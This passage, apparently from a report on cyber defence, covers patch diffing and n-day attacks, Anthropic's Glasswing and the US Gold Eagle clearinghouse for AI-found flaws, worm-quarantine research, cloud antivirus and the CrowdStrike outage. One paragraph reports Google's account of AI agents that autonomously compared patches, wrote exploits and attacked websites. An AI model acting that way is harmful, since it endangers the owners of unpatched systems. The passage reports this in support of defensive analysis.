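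Authorities may also be slow to publish what they receive. The European list of exploited flaws dates its BeyondTrust entry to 4 June, 111 days after CISA's, and credits the Finnish cybersecurity centre. European officials may have known about the flaw much earlier and entered it late, but a defender who relied on the list would have waited until June either way.

### Whether patches teach attackers

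A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so an attacker can find the fault by comparing the old and new versions. When BeyondTrust disclosed its flaw, Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability in remote access tools (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) warned that skilled attackers might quickly do this. On this view, each disclosure helps attackers and puts everyone who patches slowly at risk.

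Google suggests that n-days may be growing because attackers are using AI to analyse patches and announcements, which is easier than finding new flaws, according to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026). Google has not measured this effect. But in November 2026 it described a server holding a system of AI agents designed to compare software before and after a patch, identify the flaw, write an exploit and use it. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google called this the first attack it had observed in which AI found and exploited flaws without human help. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

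The BeyondTrust case suggests that published exploit code is a bigger danger than the patch. Hacktron withheld the technical details to give customers time. Rapid7 published working code on the fourth day, and SecurityWeek reports that attacks began within 24 hours. Defused Cyber, which watches for such attacks, said that every exploit it had seen used a script for Nuclei, a free scanning tool. These attackers seem to have copied a script without having to study the patch. The first group of attackers Google described may have worked out the flaw alone, since Google's "within four days" could mean before Rapid7's release. Defenders also use exploit code, for instance to check that a patch works, but many of BeyondTrust's customers had only two working days to install the patch before Rapid7 published its code.

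The usual reply to the objection is that attackers find flaws without help from disclosure. The Chinese hackers who breached the Treasury did not need a patch to learn from, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025. If vendors kept quiet about flaws, customers who host their own systems would have no reason to update quickly, and attackers who already knew about the flaws would keep exploiting them undisturbed. Defenders also learn from disclosures. Variant analysis, which starts from known flaws, led Hacktron's agents to a flaw closely related to the one used against the Treasury.

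Whether disclosing a flaw reduces harm depends largely on how likely attackers are to find it without disclosure. Suppose 8,500 systems have a flaw. If the vendor discloses it, 40% of owners patch before the attacks begin, and attackers break into half of the remaining 5,100 systems, or 2,550. If the vendor keeps quiet, nobody patches, and an attacker who finds the flaw can work unnoticed and break into 5,100. With these invented numbers, disclosure does less harm if attackers have more than a 50% chance of finding the flaw on their own. If 80% of owners patch in time, disclosure leads to only 850 break-ins, and the threshold falls to about 17%.

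AI strengthens the case for disclosure by making attackers more likely to find undisclosed flaws, but weakens it by shortening the time between a patch and the first attack. So far the evidence mildly favours defenders. VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, about the same rate as for other flaws. Its researcher Patrick Garrity concludes that AI is currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the vendor does. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam notes that zero-day attacks have barely increased. He told ITPro that attackers might be using AI to find many new flaws and keeping them hidden, but he thinks this is less likely.

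Better AI could eventually leave attackers with fewer flaws to find. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security products, expects developers to use such models while they write software, which would make the code harder to exploit than ever. He also warns of a dangerous period before then, while vendors repair software already in use. Each repair will give attackers another patch to study. Withholding the patches would leave the flaws open, so vendors can help most by installing each patch before announcing it, as BeyondTrust did for its cloud customers.

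## Project Glasswing and Gold Eagle: pooling flaws that AI finds

BeyondTrust could protect its cloud customers before announcing its flaw because it ran their systems. Nobody can do that for most open-source software, because anyone may copy and run it. The people who maintain it are often volunteers, and AI models now find thousands of possible flaws in their code. Two programmes that started in 2026, the AI developer Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a US government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, try to get these findings to people who can fix the flaws before attackers find them.

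### How a finding reaches a maintainer

Anthropic announced Glasswing in April 2026, when it decided that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too good at finding flaws to release publicly right away. More than 40 organisations got access first, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. They may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, but they can share what they find with outsiders such as maintainers and regulators. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

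One partner, the Apache Software Foundation, is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Over three days in August 2026, it scanned 230 code repositories with Mythos. Beforehand, 75 project teams had written threat models, which describe what a program must protect and what it deliberately leaves to whoever runs it. The foundation's security staff report in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) that scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less. The threat models also spared maintainers many findings they would have dismissed as out of scope. The foundation sends sensitive findings privately to the affected project.

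Partners depend on continued access to Mythos. The Record reported that the Trump administration made Anthropic take the model offline in June 2026 because of security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later.

Anthropic itself also scans open-source software. Each finding begins as a candidate, which may be only a crash the model triggered or a guess about a weakness. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainer if the problem is real. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), the maintainer normally has 90 days before Anthropic publishes the flaw. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

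That policy, last updated in March, also says that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding before Anthropic reports it. But by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of 5,087 reports (63%) to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings.

### From 37,966 findings to a few hundred fixes

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that counts findings at each stage, and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry contains little more than a hash of the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal the unpatched flaw, but it lets Anthropic prove, when it later publishes the details, that it has not altered them. The table compares the dashboard of 2 November with VulnCheck's count of the ledger. All percentages are shares of the 37,966 candidates.

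| Stage | Anthropic's dashboard | VulnCheck's count of the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Models flag a possible flaw | 37,966 | – |
| An outside firm reviews it | 6,376 (16.8%) | – |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 (15.8%) | – |
| Anthropic enters it in the ledger | – | 7,349 (19.4%) |
| The entry is neither a duplicate nor withdrawn | – | 5,276 (13.9%) |
| The maintainer receives a report | 5,087 (13.4%) | 5,083 (13.4%) |
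| The maintainer responds | 3,635 (9.6%) | – |
| The maintainer fixes it | 629 (1.7%) | 217 (0.6%) |

Of VulnCheck's 5,083 reports, 4,866 still await a fix and 217 have been fixed. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), which published the count, calls the 4,866 almost 13% of the 5,276 remaining entries, but they are 92% of those entries and about 13% of all candidates. It also puts the 217 fixes at less than 0.5% of the total, when they are nearly 0.6%. It describes all 5,276 entries as validated, which cannot be right if most of the reports went out without an outside check.

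The dashboard and the ledger agree almost exactly on the number of reports but differ by a factor of three on fixes. Anthropic's 45-day wait might explain some of this gap, if the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only when the wait is over, but it can't easily explain all of it. In early September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Those 421 patches should have passed the 45-day mark by November, unless Anthropic extended the wait, yet the ledger had gained only 15 fixes. Garrity, who also did the November count, concludes that fixes have stalled, but Anthropic's own dashboard gained 208 over the same period.

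Even the higher figure is small, and a patch protects only the users who install it. In a survey by the EU agency ENISA, 45% of companies that manage computer systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

The dashboard tracks the flaws that Anthropic has disclosed, so it would not show flaws that a Glasswing partner such as Microsoft finds and fixes in its own products.

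### Where the findings pile up

Findings first have to wait for someone to check them. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By 2 November, it had 37,966 candidates, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Between those dates, the models added about 20 candidates for each one that a person reviewed. Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

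The delay wastes some of the work. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If someone else could find those flaws while they waited in the queue, an attacker could have found them too.

Sending unchecked reports shortens the first queue and lengthens the second, in which reports wait for a maintainer. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, and 97 of them had patches, according to a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). From then until November, the dashboard gained about 640 reports a month but only about 100 fixes. At that pace, the 4,458 unfixed reports would take almost four years to clear, even if no new ones arrived. This is a rough measure of the strain on maintainers, not a forecast, because many of the reports may not need a security fix.

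Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, called this the "summer of bliss". Afterwards, he and a colleague told the podcaster Josh Bressers that nothing much had happened. In *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan*, Bressers (2026) summarises their view that the new tools have made flaws far easier to find but no easier to fix.

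In October Anthropic launched its Open Source Security Scanner, or OSS Scanner. Maintainers can request a scan and sort the findings themselves. They know their code, so they may judge a finding faster than an outside firm could. But they also have the least time to spare, and Garrity objects that Anthropic is shifting the burden onto the people it promised to help through Glasswing.

Larger teams cope better. In an earlier project, Anthropic scanned the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla asked for all the findings in bulk, whether or not anyone had checked them. Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the problems in a single release.

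Smaller projects may also need somebody to write the patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme that OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started for this in June. Engineers review the findings before helping with the fixes. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 (23%), and another 213 fixes are awaiting a decision. The corresponding figure on Anthropic's dashboard is 12% of reported flaws. The two lists may count different kinds of problem, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a finished patch saves maintainers more time than a report does.

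### How maintainers can confirm 95% of one sample and 11% of another

Stenberg's team joined the OSS Scanner in the autumn, and on 5 November it received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl. The scanner rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs. The remaining finding was backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

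A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can gain something from. A crash in curl would be an ordinary bug if it happened when the user typed an absurd command, but it might be a vulnerability if a stranger's website could cause it. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Most of the reports described problems that no user had ever run into.

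The European result looks much better. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions' computer systems, published a review of 27 software projects that they had examined with AI models from several companies. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible issues and confirmed 95% as genuine, according to OpenAI, which supplied some of the models.

Much of the gap between 95% and 11% may come from what each figure counts. At curl, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem. The two results are close if "genuine" in the European review means any real problem, but far apart if it means a problem that the maintainers accepted as a vulnerability. The outside firms' 94.2% confirmation rate for Anthropic's findings is also a broad measure. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

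The samples also differ in the code they cover. Maintainers of curl had already confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, so many of the easy ones were probably gone, and they had recently made it harder for a flaw to count as a low-severity vulnerability. A project that few people have examined may still contain serious mistakes. ENISA used an OpenAI model to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, including one in a program for tracking vulnerabilities. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* explains that this program never checked whether an account-recovery link had already been used. An attacker might have reused an old link to reset somebody's password and take over their account. The developers have fixed all four flaws.

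The rates also depend on which findings are counted. All 45 curl reports received a verdict, but the 95% covers only the European findings that maintainers had assessed. If maintainers started with the most convincing findings, or if ENISA's staff discarded weak ones first, the rate for everything the models produced would be lower. And 45 reports about one program aren't enough to judge how the scanner performs on others. Results were worse in an even smaller sample in May, when Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

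The models are usually right that something is wrong with the code but much less reliable about how serious it is, which is a problem for anyone deciding what to fix first. Garrity found that, among findings scored by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The Treasury had to consult the National Security Agency, the White House's cyber director and CISA. The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Treasury leads it with CISA and the Department of War.

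Glasswing passes on what one company's models find, whereas Gold Eagle is meant to take findings from everyone. If models from three AI companies found the same flaw in a program that hospitals use, each company could report it separately, and the maintainer would have to work out that the three long reports describe one mistake. Anthropic's ledger wouldn't help the other two companies spot the overlap, because each hash is computed from the full text of Anthropic's report.

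With Gold Eagle, each company can submit its report through VINCE, a web platform for coordinating disclosures that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University. The law firm Steptoe says anyone can report a flaw there, either anonymously or by leaving contact details and joining the discussion with the vendor. Gold Eagle then sorts the reports and works to get the flaws fixed, and the flaws and suggested remedies are later published on VINCE. The stated goals are to stop agencies and companies from scanning the same software twice and to tell defenders which flaws to fix first.

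Removing duplicates is hard. Anthropic found in the autumn that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings, and VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger. If one company can miss duplicates among its own reports, a clearinghouse that receives reports from many companies in different formats will miss them more often.

Ranking reports could help maintainers more than removing duplicates. In an invented example, a project receives 100 reports, of which 20 are duplicates and five describe dangerous flaws, and its maintainers can fix ten a month. Removing the duplicates shortens the work from ten months to eight. If the maintainers then take the reports in random order, a dangerous flaw waits about four months on average. A good ranking gets all five fixed in the first month. The order of repair matters a great deal because attackers exploit only a small fraction of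 flaws.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, the experts Geller (2026) interviewed similarly thought that the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. A ranking would need a better basis than the models' own severity scores, which barely separate the findings if nine in ten are rated critical or high. Jay Gazlay of CISA said in October that he needs proof of a flaw's impact before telling anybody to act on it (MeriTalk).

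Gold Eagle also can't make anyone take part. The executive order calls for "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of essential services, and SecurityWeek notes that the government built the programme with its existing powers and resources. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install a patch, but it can't order a volunteer to write one or a private hospital to install it, and an AI company can withhold its findings.

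Companies have reasons to hesitate before joining Gold Eagle. Two weeks after its launch, the government had not explained how they could take part, how it would keep their information confidential or how it would set priorities, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026). The firm advised companies to consider whether regulators might use what they submitted. Some people who find flaws may be reluctant to give an unpatched one to a programme connected to the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign computer systems. Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 Act, which may lapse again.

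Some people also questioned why the government needed another channel when VINCE already existed. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA says AI is finding too many flaws for VINCE alone to handle. Gold Eagle adds another way to report them, while CISA's existing disclosure programme continues under its established standards. CISA's answer explains the need for more capacity but doesn't address the shortage of people to write and install fixes.

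Morris writes in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports when it launched. In late October, Gazlay said the platform was still preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, which AI would sort first to pick out those that deserve a closer look. He gave no figures for flaws ranked or fixed. The firms that check Anthropic's findings had reviewed 6,376 in a year. At that rate, human reviewers could examine only a small part of Gold Eagle's expected load, so its software would have to select which reports people see.

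## Alerts that machines write, check and act on: worm research and cloud antivirus

People slow down nearly every system described so far. Even AIS, which forwards most indicators without anyone reading them, leaves recipients to decide what to block. Researchers looked for a way to avoid this delay after a series of computer worms in the early 2000s. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Slammer, the fastest of them, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too quickly for any analyst to write a useful alert.

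Worm researchers designed systems in which machines detect an attack, send one another alerts and block it automatically. Commercial antivirus services now do something similar through the vendor's servers.

### How fast a defence has to react

On 19 July 2001 the Code-Red worm began to spread through a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Sixteen days passed before most owners had fixed the flaw, and thousands still hadn't after six weeks. Patching was too slow to stop such a worm, so in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked what it would take to block its traffic automatically.

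They used a standard model of how diseases spread:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\,(1 - i), \qquad \beta = \frac{sN}{2^{32}}$$

Here *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and *s* is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second. The internet had 2³² possible addresses, about 4.3 billion, so a random try hits a vulnerable machine with probability *N*/2³². The infection grows exponentially at first, then slows as fewer vulnerable machines remain uninfected.

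In the simulations, 360,000 machines were vulnerable to Code-Red and each infected machine made ten tries a second, so β was about 0.00084 per second. At that rate, a newly infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim, and the number of infected machines doubles roughly every 14 minutes. The model in the first chapter used a steady rate of attack, but a worm's rate of attack grows because each victim becomes another attacker.

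Moore and colleagues compared two ways of blocking the traffic. Address blacklisting refuses all traffic from machines that the defence has identified as infected. Content filtering refuses any message that contains a pattern typical of the worm. In the simulations, all machines took part and received each warning simultaneously. The table shows how quickly the defence had to react to keep infections below a given level for 24 hours.

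| Tries per second by each infected machine | Highest share infected | Blacklisting | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Code-Red) | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10% | – | 2 minutes |

Blacklisting is so demanding because the defence has to identify every infected machine before it finds a victim, which a machine infected with Code-Red does in about 20 minutes. Content filtering needs only one pattern to stop every copy of the worm. This is another example of the Pyramid of Pain, since an address is easier to replace than a program. But a worm that rewrites itself with each copy could require a new pattern for each infected machine, and content filtering would then do no better than blacklisting.

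(*Internet Quarantine* gives the 18 minutes for 10% infection in one place and for 1% in another. A worm ten times as fast as Code-Red should leave a tenth of the time, or 12 minutes, to keep infections to 1%, so 10% is probably right.)

These limits allow for bad luck, because a worm that happens to find several victims early keeps its head start. After four hours without any defence, the simulated Code-Red had infected 55% of machines on average, but about 80% in its fastest runs. Moore and colleagues argue that a defence built for the average case would fail regularly.

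### Where to put the filters

Not everyone would take part in a real defence, so Moore and colleagues simulated partial participation. They placed about 339,000 of Code-Red's actual victims in a model of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet at the time, and assumed that content filtering would take two hours to react. The worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, but less than 5% when only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything they carried.

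A provider's filter protects every network whose traffic passes through it, including networks whose operators don't know about the defence. The ten best-connected providers covered almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines. BeyondTrust had a similar advantage with its cloud customers. Recruiting a few well-placed organisations can raise uptake more than recruiting thousands of ordinary members.

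A fast worm can spread widely through small gaps in a defence. With 100 providers filtering, only about 0.3% of routes between networks stayed open, but a worm making 100 tries a second still infected at least 18% of machines through those routes, no matter how quickly the defence reacted. Moore and colleagues conclude that a successful defence would have to react within minutes and cover nearly all routes, which they call "a daunting task".

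### Vigilante: alerts that contain their own proof

A filter inside the network can only inspect traffic and classify it as an attack or not by its appearance. The machines that run the vulnerable software can observe what a message does, so Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) moved the defence there in *Vigilante*. They thought nobody would adopt automatic blocking unless false alarms were extremely rare. They built a prototype for Windows, and their design would have dealt with Slammer as follows.

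1. A detector machine runs a copy of Microsoft's SQL Server database that no real user needs, so any message it receives is suspicious. The detector marks every byte that arrives from the network and follows it through the program. If the database is about to jump to an address that came from those bytes, the detector stops it.
2. The detector writes an alert that contains the attacker's message, the name of the vulnerable program, and the position of the bytes that gave the attacker control. For Slammer the alert is 457 bytes long.
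3. The detector tests its own alert and sends it to neighbouring machines, which pass it on.
4. Each receiver tries the attack on a copy of its own database inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can throw away afterwards. It first replaces the attacker's address with the address of a harmless function called "Verified". If that function runs, the receiver knows that a stranger's message can take control of its database.
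5. The receiver pauses its real database and replays the attack to work out which conditions a message must meet to succeed. It then builds a filter that blocks messages meeting those conditions.

Costa and colleagues call this a self-certifying alert. The receiver does not need to trust the sender, because it has checked that the attack works on its own software. The test can miss a real attack, such as one that depends on the exact timing of events inside the program, but it cannot confirm a false alert.

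The filter also has high transfer, as the first chapter's model defines it. For Slammer, it checks that the message begins with a particular byte, followed by a long enough run of nonzero bytes. Any version of the worm must meet both conditions, so an attacker can't evade the filter by rewriting the rest of the message. The filters for Code-Red and Blaster, another Windows worm, were less complete, and an attacker might have evaded them by shifting part of the message. None of the filters used much more than 2% of a machine's processing power.

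The table gives the times that Costa and colleagues measured for each step, with the worm speeds they used in their simulations.

| | Slammer | Blaster | Code-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable machines | 75,000 | 500,000 | 360,000 |
| Early infections per infected machine per second | 0.117 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |
| Time to write the alert | 0.018 s | 0.206 s | 2.667 s |
| Time to check it | 0.010 s | 0.018 s | 0.075 s |
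| Time to build a filter | 0.024 s | 0.273 s | 3.402 s |

In a simulated network of 500,000 machines, each of three worms began with ten infected machines. If one in every 1,000 vulnerable machines was a detector, each worm infected less than 5% of the rest, even when infected machines flooded their neighbours with fake alerts to keep them busy.

A rough calculation shows why so few detectors are enough. Slammer would reach about 1,000 machines, or 1.3% of the total, before it hit one of the 75 detectors. The alert then took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost everyone, and in that time the worm grew by about a third. If a person had spent one minute reading the alert first, the worm would have infected most of the vulnerable machines. (The simulated Slammer was probably somewhat faster than the real one. At the rate in the table, infections double about every six seconds, but the real worm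 took 8.5.)

In simulation, Vigilante became less effective when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, when checking an alert took one second, or when the outbreak began with 10,000 infected machines. Costa and colleagues tested the complete chain from detector to protected machine on only five computers, so the results for large networks depend on the simulation.

### Attacks that Vigilante cannot describe

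Okta's staff took two weeks to accept BeyondTrust's warning in 2023. A self-certifying alert would have removed any doubt, but BeyondTrust could not have written one because the attacker had stolen a valid session token, which Okta's software accepted as designed.

Vigilante's alerts cover messages that make a program jump to an address the attacker chose, run the attacker's code, or call a critical function with a value the attacker supplied. The 2026 flaw in BeyondTrust's Remote Support, which let strangers run commands, might fit the last of these. Stolen passwords and fake emails that persuade an accountant to pay a criminal don't fit any of them. BeyondTrust could show Okta its logs, but nobody could check that they were genuine by replaying them.

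An alert also contains most of what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw. This matters little to members of the network, who have filters within seconds. Everyone else, like BeyondTrust's customers after Rapid7 published its exploit code, has no automatic protection against a working attack already in circulation.

The simulated worms chose their targets at random, so they were bound to hit a detector eventually. An attacker who used the contact lists on each infected machine might never touch an unused copy of a database. An attacker who knew the defence's rules could also plan around them. *Automatically Deducing Propagation Sequences* models a defence in which local networks share alerts about infections. An automated search of the model found attack sequences that still infected every machine.

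### Nine victims in 14 minutes

When Microsoft's antivirus program can't determine whether an unfamiliar file on a customer's computer is safe, it queries Microsoft's servers. The servers use what they find in one customer's file to protect the others, so customers don't need to warn one another. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how this worked on 24 October 2017, when the Bad Rabbit ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, began to spread in Russia and Ukraine.

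At 11:17 a.m. a customer in St Petersburg downloaded ransomware disguised as an update for Flash, which played video in web browsers. The customer's antivirus program flagged the file as suspicious and queried the servers, which sent back instructions to lock the file and upload a copy. Within seconds, a machine-learning model estimated an 81.6% probability that the file was malicious. The threshold for blocking a file was 90%, so the service allowed the ransomware to run.

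Microsoft's servers then ran the copy in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it could do no damage, and recorded what it changed. Eight more customers in Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Bulgaria fell victim in the meantime. Using the sandbox results, a second model calculated a probability of 90.7%, just above the threshold. At 11:31 a customer in Ukraine downloaded the same file and the service blocked it. From then on, the service could recognise the file by its hash alone.

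In the model's terms, the delay was 14 minutes and uptake was complete among customers who had the cloud service switched on. Transfer is harder to judge, because a hash stops only an identical file but the detection models might also have recognised an altered version.

A threshold of 80% would have saved the first victim and probably the other eight. But if the model's scores are accurate probabilities, about 18% of files that score 81.6% are harmless. A 90% threshold makes sense only if wrongly blocking a harmless file does nine times as much damage as letting a malicious one run. That ratio may be reasonable even for ransomware, because the service applies its verdict to every customer who has the file, and a harmless program may be running on a million computers. After letting a file run, Microsoft can also reverse its decision a few minutes later, but that is too late for the first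 victims. Customers willing to accept more false alarms can choose a lower threshold.

Microsoft was reporting on its own product, in a post that ends by offering a free trial. It counted only victims who used its antivirus. Microsoft didn't report how many customers the service protected after the tenth, or how many harmless files it blocked that day. Still, the company probably didn't invent the story, because the post includes nine victims and a correct verdict that Microsoft ignored.

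Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that on 3 February 2018 the service blocked a new campaign of Emotet, a family of malicious programs, at its first target in North Carolina. The attackers targeted more than 1,000 other customers in the next 30 minutes, and Microsoft says it protected all of them. At that pace, a 14-minute delay like the one for Bad Rabbit would have meant more than 450 victims.

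### Detection rules written by AI

More recent measurements mostly cover how fast AI can write a detection rule, which is only one part of the delay. A project by HongCheng Wei with the security company TrendAI produced rules for attacks on cloud services in about three minutes each. University of Toronto's *Automating Cloud Threat Detection with AI* reports that in a trial with five of the company's experts, the time from investigating a threat to submitting a finished rule fell from eight hours to about 100 minutes. The experts evidently spent most of the 100 minutes on other work, and the figure excludes any review after submission.

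Amazon's cloud division has published a more detailed account of a system that writes rules to recognise web requests exploiting known flaws. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, report that more than 15 times as many serious flaws appeared in 2025 as one internal team could write rules for by hand. RuleForge starts from templates for the scanning tool Nuclei. For each flaw, a language model writes five candidate rules and can revise each up to five times. Each rule then goes through a series of checks:

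- The model invents seven malicious requests and three harmless ones, and the rule must sort at least eight of the ten correctly.
- A language model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or flag innocent requests.
- The system tries the rule on a sample of real traffic, where it should match between 10 and 500 addresses, more than 70% of them already known to be malicious.
- A security engineer reviews whatever is left.

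Garg and colleagues tested the language-model judge on fifty flaws. Using its scores and comments along with the invented requests produced as many good rules as using the requests alone, and 67% fewer rules that raised false alarms. The judge is far from reliable by itself. Given one good and one bad rule, it scores the good one higher about three-quarters of the time. When engineers compared its reasoning with their own on nine rules, its reasoning matched theirs on six and was overconfident on the other three. The judge and the model that writes the rules also come from the same family, so they may overlook the same problems.

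RuleForge isn't built to learn from an attack's first use. It collects new templates once a week, which could have been too slow for BeyondTrust's customers. Its traffic check, which applies to rules that don't examine the body of a request, would also fail a perfect rule for an attack nobody has tried yet, because the rule would match no traffic. The scoring systems for AIS and the sharing centres had the same weakness.

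Other companies check their rules differently. Miggo, which writes rules for web firewalls, runs the attack against a real firewall before and after installing the rule, and drops the rule if the attack still gets through. Miggo's *From CVE to WAF rule in minutes* describes this test as a hard requirement. Like Vigilante's test, it requires an attack that somebody can replay. At the security company Mitiga, AI agents write detections and try to defeat one another's work, but a person must approve each detection before it goes live, according to Mitiga's *Automated detection engineering FORGE*. Both accounts come from the vendors themselves, and neither includes the number of attacks the rules have stopped.

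### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A bad update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how much damage a fast network can do. CrowdStrike's software watches for attacks on customers' computers, partly from inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. Between new versions of the software, the company sends out small files of detection rules, which let it respond to new attacks without changing the program.

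CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule the company introduced in February 2024 for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the early rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to look it up.

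On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did need the 21st value. The software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. More than 8 million Windows computers got stuck in a restart loop, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Most of CrowdStrike's customers needed days to recover. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online again by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

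Before sending the file, CrowdStrike ran a program that checked the new rule against the written definition, which specified 21 values, and approved it. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, it released the rules because of tests in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of earlier rules. Loading the file onto one ordinary computer would probably have exposed the mistake.

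The CrowdStrike update looked for real attacks, so even a perfect proof of the threat would not have revealed the fault. Recipients of an automatic warning therefore need to know both that the threat exists and that their own machines can run the new rule safely. The update's short delay and nearly complete uptake, which would make a good warning more effective, made the harm worse.

CrowdStrike now tests every new rule in the component that will run it. Rules that pass go to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, or "rings". After each step, the company waits and checks for crashes or a jump in false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules. These changes make another outage on that scale less likely, but most customers now receive protection later than they used to.

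### How much checking is worth the wait

In the first chapter's starting case, each hour of delay lets attackers break into 40 more of the 10,000 defenders, so a staged rollout that takes four hours would lead to 160 more break-ins. But a faulty update would crash all 5,000 machines that install it if it were sent to everyone at once, compared with 50 if the first ring contains 1% of them. If a crash is as bad as a break-in, staging is worthwhile only when more than about 3% of updates are faulty.

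A competent company should make far fewer mistakes than that, so staging would probably do more harm than good if every update answered an attack that was spreading at that moment. Most updates don't. If only one in a hundred does, waiting leads to an average of 1.6 break-ins per update, and staging does more good than harm even if only about one update in 3,000 is faulty.

A company could release routine updates in stages and send urgent ones to everybody at once, but its staff have the least time to find mistakes in the urgent ones. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file through a channel it had built for speed, although it does not describe any emergency that day.

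A staged rollout that waits even a minute between rings is too slow against a worm as fast as Slammer, so engineers have to build automatic checks before the attack. Vigilante's checks took at most 75 milliseconds because each receiver kept a virtual machine running, ready to test the next alert. Microsoft's service instead classifies clear cases within seconds and spends minutes only on doubtful files, so a few early victims are infected during the extra checking.

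### Poisoned alerts

An attacker can also try to make an automatic defence block the wrong machines. Some defences block any machine that contacts an unusual number of others. Costa and colleagues point out that an attacker could contact many machines while forging someone else's address as the source. If the address belonged to a hospital's supplier, the defence would cut off the supplier without the attacker having to break into anything. In Vigilante, a made-up alert would fail the receiver's test. An attacker could only waste the receiver's time by sending many of them, so each machine limits how many alerts it will check from any neighbour.

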